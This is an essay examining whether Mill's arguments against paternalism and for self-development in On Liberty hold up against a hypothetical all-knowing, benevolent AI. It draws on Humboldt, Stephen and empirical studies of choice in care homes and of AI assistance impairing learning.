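# Individuality, Self-Development and Experiments in Living under an All-Knowing, Benevolent AI

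## Mill's case against paternalism and the assumption of an all-knowing AI

*On Liberty* (1859), by the British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), is about how far society may control the individual, whether by law or by the pressure of opinion. Much of the book defends leaving adults alone in matters that concern only themselves. People often sum up that defence as the claim that each of us knows our own business better than officials and neighbours do. Mill does argue this, but he also gives reasons that seem to hold even against a guardian who did know better. Readers have had little practical reason to distinguish the two kinds of argument, because no such guardian was available. Artificial intelligence gives them one, since it raises the question of what would remain of the case for letting people choose if a machine could tell how each choice would turn out for each person and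 wished everyone well.

An all-knowing AI poses a harder problem for Mill than for many other liberals, because he defends liberty by its consequences. His father, James Mill, brought him up in Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the doctrine that actions and institutions are good or bad according to their effect on human happiness. The philosopher David Brink recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* that a breakdown in Mill's early twenties left him much more concerned with feeling, culture and the growth of rounded individuals, but that he never renounced the tradition. In *On Liberty*, Mill accordingly declines to rely on abstract right and rests his whole case on utility "in the largest sense", which includes the lasting interests of human beings as creatures who can improve. He therefore cannot tell a wise guardian, as a believer in natural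 rights can, that a right holds whatever the consequences. If consequences justify liberty, someone who knew them all would seem well placed to tell us when to suspend it.

### A person's own good

Mill states the principle in the first chapter: others may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to someone else. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," he writes. They may reason with him, persuade him or beg him, but they may not compel him or make him suffer for deciding otherwise. Mill makes exceptions for children and, later, for a person who wants to sell himself into slavery. The ban covers the moral coercion of public opinion as well as legal penalties. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, calls this Mill's "antipaternalism principle" and points out, in discussing free speech, that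 Mill worried about private control as well as government control. The worry about private control is relevant if a company, rather than a government, runs the guardian AI.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. Suppose a man with diabetes keeps biscuits in his kitchen. Mill would not object if the man's sister told him every Sunday that they were damaging his eyesight, even if he found this tiresome. If she throws them out while he is at work to protect his health, that is paternalism. It would not be paternalism if he had asked her to do it, or if she only needed the shelf space.

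Suppose the sister's interference works. He grumbles, but his blood sugar comes down, and a year later he is better off than he would have been with the biscuits. This is successful paternalism, meaning paternalism that makes the person better off, all things counted. That condition is demanding because it counts his annoyance and anything else he lost through the interference. If running his own kitchen is itself part of what makes his life go well, the benefits must outweigh that loss too.

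### What the guardian gets wrong

Most of Mill's case against the sister concerns what she doesn't know. In the fourth chapter, Mill holds that the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances far beyond anyone else's. Society has to work from general presumptions, which may be false. Even when they are true, people who barely know the case may well misapply them. This is the argument from ignorance, that outsiders know a person's good less well than the person does. Mill also argues that, compared with the man himself, nobody except those strongly attached to him has more than a trifling interest in how his life goes.

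The argument Mill ranks strongest combines the two. When the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". A majority judging someone's private life is at best giving some people's opinion of what is good for other people, and very often it is only expressing its own distaste.

Mill imagines an objector who accepts that society should not suppress new ways of living, but asks why it may not forbid what all human experience has condemned, such as drunkenness, gambling and idleness. Such laws would keep each generation from repeating the same mistakes without preventing any promising experiment. Mill replies that society has had everyone's whole childhood in which to make them prudent, and has itself to blame if it failed. He adds that people of any spirit rebel against coercion, as when the coarse manners of Charles II's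 reign followed Puritan rule, and that a man who ruins himself is on the whole a useful warning to others. Mill concedes that it is easy to imagine an ideal public that leaves people alone in all uncertain matters and forbids only what universal experience has condemned, but he asks where anyone has seen such a public.

Mill's argument is a very strong reply to Victorian busybodies, but it concerns the publics that have existed. If we assume an ideal public, his question about whether one has ever existed no longer matters. His point about rebellion also loses most of its force, because a guardian who could foresee that a prohibition would backfire would not issue it.

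Brink reaches a similar conclusion by a more general route. He finds two explicit reasons in *On Liberty* for a blanket ban on paternalism. Politicians will abuse the power to protect citizens by using it for their own purposes, and even well-meaning rulers will misjudge what is good for citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats both as fairly strong grounds for denying the state broad discretion to interfere. Neither is an objection to paternalism that succeeds. Brink sees the same gap in the argument that free speech helps us find the truth, which gives no reason to oppose a censor who suppressed all and only false beliefs. Many people would still object to successful paternalism because they think everyone has a right to be imprudent in his own affairs. Brink claims only that these two arguments don't support that objection. He finds more help in Mill's view of happiness,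 which makes successful paternalism harder to achieve than it looks.

One sentence in the fourth chapter might seem to count against this reading. Mill writes that any errors a man is likely to commit against advice and warning are far outweighed by the evil of letting others "constrain him to what they deem his good". He could mean that the constraint is itself an evil, even when the others are right. But the word "deem" allows that they may be mistaken, and Mill does not explain at that point what else the evil would consist of. He would still need an argument against constraint by a guardian who is right.

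### Three objections to living by custom

Mill makes the argument in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, on individuality, by which he means having desires, judgments and a plan of life that are one's own and that one has developed oneself. The most important passage is about custom and hardly concerns coercion. In it, Mill asks why a person shouldn't simply live as the people around him do. He grants that it would be absurd to behave as if nobody had learned anything before we were born, that the young should be taught what experience has established, and that other people's traditions are evidence that deserves some deference. But he holds that it is up to each adult to work out which part of that experience applies to him.

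Suppose the children in a family customarily become doctors, and a daughter is wondering whether to do the same. Mill's first objection to simply following custom is that the experience behind it may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. Perhaps the family has only known medicine in one prosperous town, or credits the profession with comforts that came from inherited money.

The second is that the custom may be sound but not suit this person. Medicine may be a good life for most people brought up as she was but a poor one for her. Mill writes, "Customs are made for customary circumstances, and customary characters," and her circumstances or character may be unusual.

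Mill's third objection applies even when the custom is good and suits her. If she becomes a doctor merely because that is what her family does, Mill says she has made no choice, even if it is the right life for her. Conforming has developed in her none of the qualities that distinguish a human being. People exercise perception, judgment, discriminative feeling, mental activity and even moral preference only when they choose, and these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use.

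The worries about narrow experience and about misfit are both worries that the guidance is wrong, either in general or for the person being guided, so better information resolves them. A sufficiently well-informed adviser would meet the complaint about misfit better than any custom could, since a custom has to serve everybody and the adviser could attend to that person alone. More information cannot resolve the worry about unused faculties, because Mill raises it while conceding that the guidance is right. He plainly knew what he was conceding, because he does it again a little further on, when he says that a man might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using judgment, foresight or self-control at all. Mill then asks what the man's "comparative worth as a human being" would be.

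Mill argues in the same two steps in the chapter on free discussion. He says that we can never be sure the opinion we want to silence is false, "and if we were sure, stifling it would be an evil still". He meant the case for liberty to hold even if the argument from our fallibility failed.

Mill even applied his case against paternalism to a guardian who knows everything. According to what he calls the Calvinistic theory of life, all the good that people are capable of consists in obeying God, and the only capacity they need is that of surrendering to God's will. Mill replies that if a good being made us, it makes more sense to believe that this being gave us our faculties to use and delights when we use them. He is disputing what a perfectly benevolent being would want, so his reply doesn't depend on doubting God's knowledge or on arguing that those who claim to speak for God may have misheard.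 It is less clear whether the reply applies to a machine, which did not make us.

The argument about unused faculties counts only against following guidance merely because it is the custom, and Mill accepts that following custom intelligently is better than following it blindly. The argument does not count against a daughter who looked into medicine, weighed it against the alternatives and joined the family practice. To turn it into a case against paternalism, one must also show that a guardian's interference leaves people like a daughter who drifted into the practice, not like one who considered it first. Even that would show only that interference has a disadvantage to weigh against whatever good the guardian does, whereas Mill wanted to prohibit it.

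### What the AI knows, wants and does

An all-knowing, benevolent AI knows how every option would turn out for each person and wants what is good for them.

The AI knows everything that would follow from each option open to each adult, including the effects on health, money and friendships, how the life would feel from the inside, and what sort of person it would produce. It also knows what would follow from its own interventions. It can compare the diabetic man's year without biscuits with his year with them, taking his resentment into account, and it makes no mistakes about which year is better for him. The assumption leaves open whether a life goes better through pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, the exercise of one's capacities or some mixture, but the AI knows the answer, including whether managing one's own kitchen badly is part of living well.

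An AI like this would presumably also foresee what people will choose, but foreseeing a choice does not interfere with it. Mill sets aside freedom of the will in the first sentence of *On Liberty* because his subject is what people may do to one another. Whether a foreseen choice is free is likewise a separate question from whether the AI may interfere with it.

The AI seeks each person's good for that person's sake. It has no interests of its own, does not serve a company's revenue or a government's convenience, and never mistakes its own tastes for someone's welfare, as Mill complained that majorities do. The puzzle concerns only choices whose effects fall on the chooser, because Mill already allows society to step in when a choice harms other people.

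An all-knowing AI is an idealisation that no existing system comes near, but in at least one narrow field AI already judges better than professionals. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that, on more than 300 highly unusual medical cases, the diagnostic system behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) was more than twice as accurate as general physicians using textbooks and the internet. The question of whether the daughter should have been a doctor does not have a right answer that someone can look up afterwards, or not in the same way that a diagnosis does, but the assumption is that the AI knows the answer to it as well.

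An all-knowing, benevolent AI could command, set defaults or only advise. Commands here include blocking or penalising an option, as when the AI locks the kitchen cupboard. A default applies unless the person acts, as when the AI leaves biscuits out of a man's weekly grocery order and he has to add them back. If the AI only advises, it tells him what the biscuits will do. Mill's principle rules out the commands, which are plainly paternalistic. Mill allows others to press even unwelcome advice on a man, so long as "he himself is the final judge". Defaults are harder to classify, because they leave every option open but rely on people not bothering to change them.

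Mill's principle concerns compulsion and so does not restrict an AI that only advises, but the worry about unused faculties still applies if that AI is never wrong. Mill had in mind advice from fallible friends and neighbours, which a person could reject because he thought it was mistaken. Someone who believed in the AI's record could not reject its advice on that ground. Refusing would mean knowingly choosing the worse option, so most people would presumably comply most of the time. Someone who always complied without looking into the reasons would be in the same position as the daughter who drifted into medicine, even though no one had compelled him.

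Under the test Mill applies in the first chapter of On Liberty, an AI's superior knowledge would not justify treating adults like children. One passage there might seem to support such treatment. Mill says that societies not yet capable of improving through free discussion (he had in mind peoples whom he called barbarians) can do no better than obey "an Akbar or a Charlemagne", if they are lucky enough to find one. But this exception depends on whether conviction and persuasion can improve the governed, however wise the ruler is. If anything, an AI that could explain itself well would make persuasion easier and compulsion harder to excuse.

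If the AI is all-knowing and benevolent, Mill's arguments from ignorance and from abuse of power no longer apply, and neither do his complaints that a custom may be narrow or may not suit a person. Three goods are still candidates for what liberty protects. One is developed faculties, the powers of observation, judgment, foresight, discrimination, self-control and moral preference that grow as a person uses them. Another is authorship, which means that a person's life follows from their own choices, whatever those choices achieve or train. To be a separate good, authorship would have to matter even for someone whose faculties were fully developed and who had nothing more to learn from choosing.

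The last of the three candidate goods is the knowledge that comes from varied lives, and it looks the most vulnerable to the assumption of an all-knowing AI. Mill wanted people to be free to try out different ways of life, which he called experiments of living, so that they and others could find out what those lives are worth. But he recommends the experiments "while mankind are imperfect", and he values diversity of opinion only until people are much better at seeing all sides of the truth. If an AI already knew every result, the experiments would seem unnecessary. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended liberty as firmly as Mill did, thought that omniscience would leave little case for liberty.

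## How making choices develops a person's faculties

Mill thinks the daughter who drifts into medicine has gained nothing as a person by doing so, even if medicine suits her. He never sets the reasoning out in steps, but the third chapter of *On Liberty* contains all of these:

1. A person's faculties grow only when that person uses them.
2. Choosing how to act uses them.
3. Following guidance merely because it is guidance does not use them, however good the guidance is.
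4. Having developed faculties is a leading part of well-being.
5. So guidance that takes the place of choice costs a person something, even when the guidance is right.

Mill's claim that faculties grow only through use is psychological, and he had no experiments to support it, though psychologists have since run some. He also makes the stronger claim that relying on other people's judgments is harmful. Mill thinks that if someone adopts an opinion without being convinced by the grounds for it, his reason is likely to get weaker, and that if he acts from motives foreign to his character, his feelings become "inert and torpid". Mill exempts acts that involve affection or other people's rights, so on his view a man who sits through operas because his wife loves them isn't harmed.

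### Choosing an occupation, step by step

Suppose the daughter spends a year deciding between medicine and structural engineering instead of drifting. Mill lists the faculties a person needs in order to choose a plan of life, and she would clearly use each of them during that year. (Moral preference comes from another of his lists, a few lines earlier.) The last column shows what remains for her to do if she asks an all-knowing AI which profession to enter and it answers "engineering".

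| Faculty | What she does in her year of deciding | What remains after the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Spends a week at her aunt's surgery and notices that she dreads the waiting room | Nothing |
| Activity in gathering material | Writes to two engineers and finds out what the training costs | Asking the question |
| Reasoning and judgment, to foresee | Works out what her days would be like at forty in each profession | Nothing |
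| Discrimination | Separates wanting to be a doctor from wanting to please her father, and decides | Deciding whether to comply |
| Moral preference | Asks how much it matters to her to help people she can see | Very little |
| Firmness and self-control | Carries on after failing an examination in her second year | Nearly all of it |

Firmness would be the least affected, because the AI cannot sit her examinations for her. But she could ask it whether to persist each time she wavered. It would know the answer, and she would then have no decision of her own to hold to.

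Mill says that people exercise these qualities "exactly in proportion" to how much of their conduct they settle by their own judgment and feelings, so the loss is a matter of degree. If she only asks the AI what engineers earn, she skips a morning's research but still does everything else herself.

Mill also thought that wanting things takes practice. Someone who acts from custom gets no practice in "desiring what is best", and he describes contemporaries who follow convention without giving up any inclination of their own, because it never occurs to them to have one. He says a person whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam-engine. An all-knowing AI would tell the daughter what she in particular would enjoy, whereas Victorian opinion pushed people towards what was usual. But if she always learned her own tastes by asking, she would get very little practice in forming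 them.

### Humboldt's two conditions

Mill took the ideal of self-development from Wilhelm von Humboldt (1767–1835), a Prussian scholar and statesman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm von Humboldt*, he took leave from the civil service in 1791 and in 1792 wrote down his views on how far a government should look after its citizens. Fear of censorship kept the full treatise out of print until 1851, after his death. Mill took the motto of *On Liberty* from the 1854 English translation.

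Humboldt argues in *Of the Individual Man* that the true end of a human being is the "highest and most harmonious development" of that person's powers into a consistent whole. This requires freedom and what he calls a variety of situations, because monotonous circumstances hold back even the freest person. People tend to become one-sided because they can put their energy into only one kind of activity at a time. They can correct this by learning to combine their powers and by associating with people who have developed differently. Nobody else can develop a person's powers for them, because whatever a person receives from outside is "only as the grain of seed" until their own activity makes it grow.

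Humboldt complained that governments make people alike. An all-knowing AI might avoid this by advising each person separately, which could send them in very different directions. But it could still reduce the variety within each person's life. In the third chapter of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt holds that freedom teaches adults because it allows obstacles to arise and gives people the chance to become skilled at meeting them. An AI that steered someone around every obstacle would also keep them from learning those skills.

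Humboldt is stricter about advice than Mill is. He thinks the best teaching puts every possible solution in front of the citizen and lets him choose, or better still, describes the difficulties and lets him find the solution himself. A state that tells citizens the best course falls far short of this, even if it only recommends the course and gives its arguments. By this standard, an AI that gives advice is a poor teacher unless it only lays out options. Humboldt also predicts that people who are used to guidance will feel relieved of an anxiety that someone else now carries, readily give up what spontaneity they have left, and come to blame their failings on whoever directed them.

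Humboldt mentions the objection that it matters more for the land to be well tilled than for the farmer to be very skilful, but he puts off answering it. Mill's best-known passage about machines reads like an answer.

### The good path and the automatons

Just before that passage, Mill asks about the comparative worth of a man guided along a good path. He expects readers to rank this man below someone who found the same path unaided, and most of them probably will. But ranking him lower doesn't imply that he is worse off. We may admire a climber more than a passenger in the cable car without thinking that the passenger had a worse day.

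Mill needs the guided man to have missed something that is good for him, because his case for liberty rests on well-being. He makes the connection later in the chapter, where he says that a person who develops individuality "becomes more valuable to himself" and has a greater fullness of life. That is more of an assertion than an argument. (Authorship might be good for him too, but it is a separate matter from his faculties.)

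Mill then imagines machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He says it would be "a considerable loss" to replace even the people of his own day with these machines, though he thought those people badly stunted. Peter Levine, in *Victorians warn us about AI*, takes this to mean that the point of life is to develop one's capacities, not to achieve practical ends. He concludes that a life in which other minds or machines handle the important matters has no value. He thinks present AI tools are an urgent threat because they may guide us along a good path while handling those matters for us.

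Levine goes further than Mill, who speaks only of comparative worth and of a loss, which leaves room for a guided life to have plenty of value. Mill's automatons are also weaker evidence than they seem. He imagines machines replacing people, which nearly every moral theory would count as a loss. Even someone who cared only about pleasure would object, because the automatons presumably enjoy nothing. Under a guardian AI, people still exist and enjoy themselves, but a machine makes their decisions.

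I find the end of Mill's list more telling than the exchange.

Whether a guardian AI deprives people of anything depends on why developed faculties matter. If they matter only for the results they produce, running one's own life is more like building a house, which keeps the rain out just as well when machinery builds it. If using them matters in itself, running one's own life is more like praying, which achieves nothing unless a person does it.

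### Why developed faculties matter

These faculties might matter because they are useful. Someone who has practised judging makes better choices later, so on this view the daughter's year of deciding prepares her for later decisions. An AI that is always at hand makes that preparation unnecessary, much as a till spares a shopkeeper from adding up in his head. Humboldt warned that people who rely on another's strength are in a hopeless position when it fails them in an emergency. That is a good reason to stay in practice if the AI might be wrong or offline, but not if it is all-knowing and always available.

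Developed faculties might instead matter for the pleasures they make possible. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill holds that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer a way of life that employs their higher faculties, even when it brings more discontent. Guidance need not deprive anyone of these pleasures. Even if the AI planned her whole life, the daughter could read poetry, follow a mathematical proof and play in a string quartet, and the AI would probably pick better poems than she would. She would miss only the pleasures that need self-direction, such as the satisfaction of working out a hard decision and seeing it turn out well.

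How much that matters depends on what a higher pleasure is. Brink points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Mill uses "pleasure" sometimes for a state of mind and sometimes for the activity that causes it. If he means the state of mind, an AI could look for another way to produce it. If he means the activity, then directing one's own life may be a higher pleasure, and its value doesn't depend only on how it feels.

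That comes close to perfectionism, the view that developing and exercising human capacities is good in itself. Brink (1992), in *Mill's Deliberative Utilitarianism*, argues that Mill consistently rejects the idea that happiness is just pleasure, and that he sees the exercise of one's rational capacities as the dominant component of happiness. Part of the evidence is that Mill explains the preference for the higher life by a sense of dignity. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green saw that this explanation undermines the idea that happiness is just pleasure, because it implies that people enjoy these activities because they are valuable, rather than the other way round.

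A perfectionist has to explain why deliberation is so important among human capacities. Brink finds an answer in Mill's *A System of Logic*. People are responsible agents because they can ask whether their desires are appropriate and regulate their conduct accordingly. Brink argues that if happiness should reflect the sort of beings we are, then using these capacities can be its main ingredient.

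On the perfectionist view, deliberating is itself part of what makes the daughter's life go well. An AI can give her the conclusion she would have reached after a year of deliberation, but it cannot deliberate for her.

The argument from faculties still holds under an all-knowing AI mainly if perfectionism is true, and a reader who thinks that only pleasure counts can reasonably reject it. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Brink admits that this definition is misleading on his interpretation, but argues that his interpretation best reconciles the various things Mill says. He also denies that Mill treats liberty as good in itself. On his reading, liberties matter because people need them to exercise their deliberative capacities, and some provide much more exercise than others. Choosing a profession involves deciding what sort of person to be, whereas choosing whether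 to wear a seat belt hardly does. If the AI locked away the diabetic man's biscuits, he would lose very little practice in deliberating, so the argument from faculties is only a weak objection to doing so.

### The all-seeing despot

Mill also had a view about why people who follow guidance would stop thinking even if nobody prevented them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he takes up the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot. He grants the good despot for the sake of argument, but notes that to govern that well, the monarch would have to be "an all-seeing one", informed in detail about every branch of administration in every district, despite having no more hours in the day than anyone else.

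Mill says that if that difficulty were overcome, one man of superhuman mental activity would manage the affairs of "a mentally passive people". He argues that only a few people in a generation will take the trouble to think when the thought is to have "no outward effect", or train for work they will never be allowed to do. The rest need the prospect of some practical use. The public under a good despot would therefore know about public affairs only as people know about a craft when they have never handled a tool. Their feelings would shrink as well, since "the food of feeling is action", and someone with nothing to do for his country will not care about it.

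Mill is writing about government, and he allows that under a despot a few scholars would still study for pleasure, officials would learn their trade, and the ordinary business of life, which each family has to do for itself, would preserve some practical intelligence within a narrow range. A guardian AI could decide these everyday matters too. Mill's despot decides on wars and taxes but leaves the daughter to find her own profession, so on his account her mind would get less exercise under the AI than under the despot.

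This objection could apply even to an AI that only advises and leaves people the final say. Suppose the daughter thought the matter through for herself. If she reached the AI's answer, nothing would change, and if she reached a different one and acted on it, she would be worse off. She would therefore have little reason to think about it. Mill supposed that a despot makes thought useless by forbidding people to act on it, but perfect advice could make it useless even if people were free to act as they chose.

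He may have exaggerated how much people need a practical use for their thinking. Millions of people work hard at chess, although computers have long played it better than any human. But a player's own move decides what happens on the board, and few would spend twenty minutes on a move if the computer's choice were going to be played regardless. This suggests that people will think hard even when the result has no practical use, as long as something they care about depends on what they decide.

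Mill adds that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it so thoroughly weakens people's energies. He says Augustus's mild rule left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against his harsher successor, Tiberius. If an all-knowing, benevolent AI never gave way to a worse ruler, only the loss of energy would count against it. Mill also considers a despot who keeps his power in reserve and lets people largely govern themselves, which raises different problems.

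### Advice, free time and the burden of choosing

Following good advice takes judgment too. A patient has to decide which doctor to trust, describe the symptoms, and fit the treatment into a working week. Mill would have to agree, since he says it is to the average man's honour that he can follow wise people's initiative "with his eyes open". This takes real effort when the advisers are human, because they are sometimes wrong. If an AI were never wrong and understood even badly framed questions, people would mostly just have to decide once to trust it.

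The daughter could still ask for the AI's reasons and work through them until she saw for herself why engineering suited her. Mill should count that as using her understanding. It would exercise her faculties less than finding the answer herself would, just as following a proof takes less thought than discovering one, but it would be far from blind imitation. The objection therefore limits his argument to guidance that people follow without examining it. Mill can reply that an infallible adviser gives them no practical reason to examine anything.

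A harder objection is that people may be able to develop their faculties through choices that aren't about how to live. If the AI saved the daughter a year of choosing a profession, she could spend that year learning the violin, which takes observation, judgment and self-control. Mill says that people exercise their faculties "only in making a choice", and a violinist constantly makes choices about fingering and phrasing.

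Part of a Millian reply comes from Humboldt, who wanted people to develop all their powers together. The violin will teach her patience, but it gives her little practice in working out what she owes her parents or what is worth wanting. Mill's point about motives also supports the reply. An all-knowing AI knows the best fingering for every passage, and if it supplied that too, practising would train her much less. The objector has to assume that the AI withholds some of its advice, and so concedes that people need some area where their own decisions count.

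Mill has one more reply, which he made about despots who educate their subjects. Whatever strengthens people's faculties, he says, makes them want to use those faculties more freely, so real education eventually leads people to claim control of their own actions. If he is right, people who spent their free time developing their faculties would not be content for long to have their lives planned for them. The objection still succeeds in part, because none of this shows that people must make any particular decision for themselves. Mill can use self-development to defend only a wide enough range of choices that matter.

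Many people, though, find choosing a burden and would be glad to have the AI take it over. Mill observes that a way of life that keeps one person's faculties in their best order can be "a distracting burthen" to another, crushing all inner life. He was defending variety, but directing one's own life might be such a burden for some people. His usual answer to complaints about effort is that we should ask people who have experienced both ways of living, and that they choose the more demanding one. This argument is risky because it lets him dismiss anyone who disagrees as having faculties too weak to judge.

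A Millian would do better to concede that some people are like this and point out that they can ask for help. If the daughter wants the AI to choose her pension, and can take the decision back next year, she is using her liberty and the AI is not being paternalistic. Mill objects to selling oneself into slavery because the seller gives up all future use of liberty in a single act. Brink thinks the principle applies beyond slavery, since the reason for protecting choices does not extend to a choice that permanently ends one's capacity to make them. That principle would not protect a choice to hand all future decisions to an AI permanently.

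### Stephen's doubts about ordinary people

Mill's ideal can also seem meant for a gifted minority. He calls the few people whose experiments improve on established practice "the salt of the earth", and he calls the public a "collective mediocrity". In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), the lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen argued that Mill had "too favourable an estimate of human nature". Stephen thought that most people are idle and absorbed in petty routine, and that goodness has to come to them from outside. He did not oppose liberty as such, and Law & Liberty's *A Victorian Case for Ordered Liberty* classes him as a classical liberal. In *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found much of the book perverse but conceded that Stephen had identified the right arguments against *On Liberty*.

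Mill can answer the charge that his ideal is only for the gifted. He says that people of superior mind are not the only ones entitled to live in their own way, and the faculties he lists are ordinary. A woman raising three children on a small wage uses foresight and self-control every day, very likely more than a philosopher does.

Mill has more trouble with Stephen's claim that most people will not improve if left alone. He agrees that people were in a poor state, and his description of his contemporaries, with their withered capacities and borrowed opinions, is as unflattering as anything in Stephen. But Mill thinks people are dull because they follow custom instead of choosing for themselves, while Stephen thinks their dullness is why they need direction. Someone on Stephen's side might add that restraint is good training. Mill replies that restraining a person merely out of displeasure,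 in matters that do not affect the good of others, develops nothing valuable except the strength to resist. A kind and reasonable AI would presumably provoke very little resistance, so its subjects would not gain even that strength.

Mill and Stephen could only guess who was right, but an all-knowing AI would know for each person. Suppose it found that Mill was right about the daughter, who would grow a great deal by choosing for herself, and that Stephen was right about her brother, who would choose lazily for fifty years and learn nothing. Judged only by its effect on their faculties, guidance would hold her back a lot and him hardly at all. The AI would then have a reason to leave her free and to direct him, although Mill's principle protects them equally.

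## What experiments show about abilities when someone else decides

Mill claimed that faculties weaken without use. Letting someone else decide could affect people's abilities in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A surgeon who leaves the stitching to a machine for ten years may lose her skill at it. A trainee who has always had the machine may never learn to stitch. A man who hands over most of his decisions may become a worse judge in general, even of matters where he has never used a machine. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the surgeon's loss "deskilling" and the trainee's failure to learn "never-skilling". Mill worried mostly about general judgment, which is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

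### Choices in care homes

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many nursing-home residents were in poor shape partly because they had almost nothing to decide. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) describes their experiment in a Connecticut home. They chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On the fourth floor, the administrator gave a talk stressing residents' responsibility for themselves, and the residents got some choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff watered the plants. The fourth-floor residents became more alert and active, and their general sense of well-being improved.

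When Langer and Rodin went back eighteen months later, the fourth-floor residents still looked better on the nurses' ratings, and seven of 47 had died, compared with thirteen of 44 on the second floor. The difference in deaths, which people tend to remember, misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Langer and Rodin had miscalculated how unlikely such a gap would be by chance, and they published a correction in 1978.

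Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors rather than individual residents, so any other difference between the floors, such as an unusually cheerful nurse, could account for part of the result. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* also lists only 45 respondents, with a non-response rate of 51%.

Someone who controls an event can usually predict it as well, so the benefit in the Connecticut experiment might have come from predictability. The psychologist Richard Schulz tested control and predictability separately, and he assigned people individually. He sent student visitors to about forty residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the students came and how long they stayed. Others had no say but knew the schedule in advance. The rest got visits at random times or no visits at all. The residents who controlled the visits ended up in better health and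 spirits than those with random visits or none, as Mill would have expected. But the residents who only knew the schedule did about as well, and an all-knowing AI could give people a schedule.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents between two and three and a half years after the visits stopped. The groups that had gained from the visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. The residents lost company as well as control, so it is hard to say which loss hurt them. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of giving people control and then taking it away. In Connecticut, nobody withdrew the message that residents were responsible for themselves, which may be why the benefits there seemed to last.

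Another possibility is that the message had more effect than the choices. In *The Importance of Perceived Control*, Lawrence Perlmuter and Richard Monty (1977) describe experiments on humans and animals in which the mere illusion of control improved performance. If something similar happened on the fourth floor, a guardian could keep people lively by letting them think they were deciding, whereas Mill's argument requires the deciding itself to have an effect. The experiments by Schulz and by Langer and Rodin are decent evidence that frail people's well-being improves when they have something to look after or look forward to. They don't show that people's faculties improve, because neither study tested whether anyone became a better judge of anything.

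### Answers and hints in a mathematics class

Research on AI assistance comes closer to Mill's premise, because researchers can take the help away and see what people can do alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* puts the sample at nearly 1,000 students in about fifty ordinary classes, who spent four ninety-minute sessions on the topics in the trial. Some students practised without AI, some used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would give them the answer, and others used a version that the researchers had set up as a tutor, which gave hints but not the answer. Everyone then took a test without help.

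According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with a chatbot that gave answers solved 48% more practice problems than students working alone, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with a chatbot tutor that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than those working alone and did no better or worse on the test. The researchers, Bastani and colleagues, think students used the answer-giving chatbot as a crutch.

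The hint-giving tutor matters for Mill's argument because it shows that help itself did not cause the harm. Students did worse when the chatbot let them skip the thinking. But students who got hints ended up no more able than they would have been after an hour of working without help, even though their practice scores looked impressive.

Mill tends to settle disputes about ways of living by asking people who have tried both. The trial gives some reason to distrust that method here, because people whose faculties were failing to develop might not notice. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI, including the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

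*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, much longer than the four sessions at one school, and uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform. It links generative AI to students spending less time on each problem and learning less from it. Nobody assigned students to use AI, though. The estimate relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students were supervised, so other differences between those problems and students could distort it.

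### Adults learning something new

The students in Turkey were teenagers, and Mill did not intend his principle to cover children. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 adults who wrote code regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without help. The average score was 50% for those with the assistant and 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to it.

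The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This is close to Humboldt's claim that people learn from obstacles, though he was thinking of citizens and their governments.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four people had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to find their mistakes, and they took longer and averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people with no AI. Two people let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the better scorers may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after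 the tasks, so it didn't test how much people would remember later.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After stricter warnings in the next pilot, about a quarter still did. Participants' pay did not depend on how well they finished. This should discourage anyone who hopes that people will put an all-knowing adviser aside to exercise their faculties.

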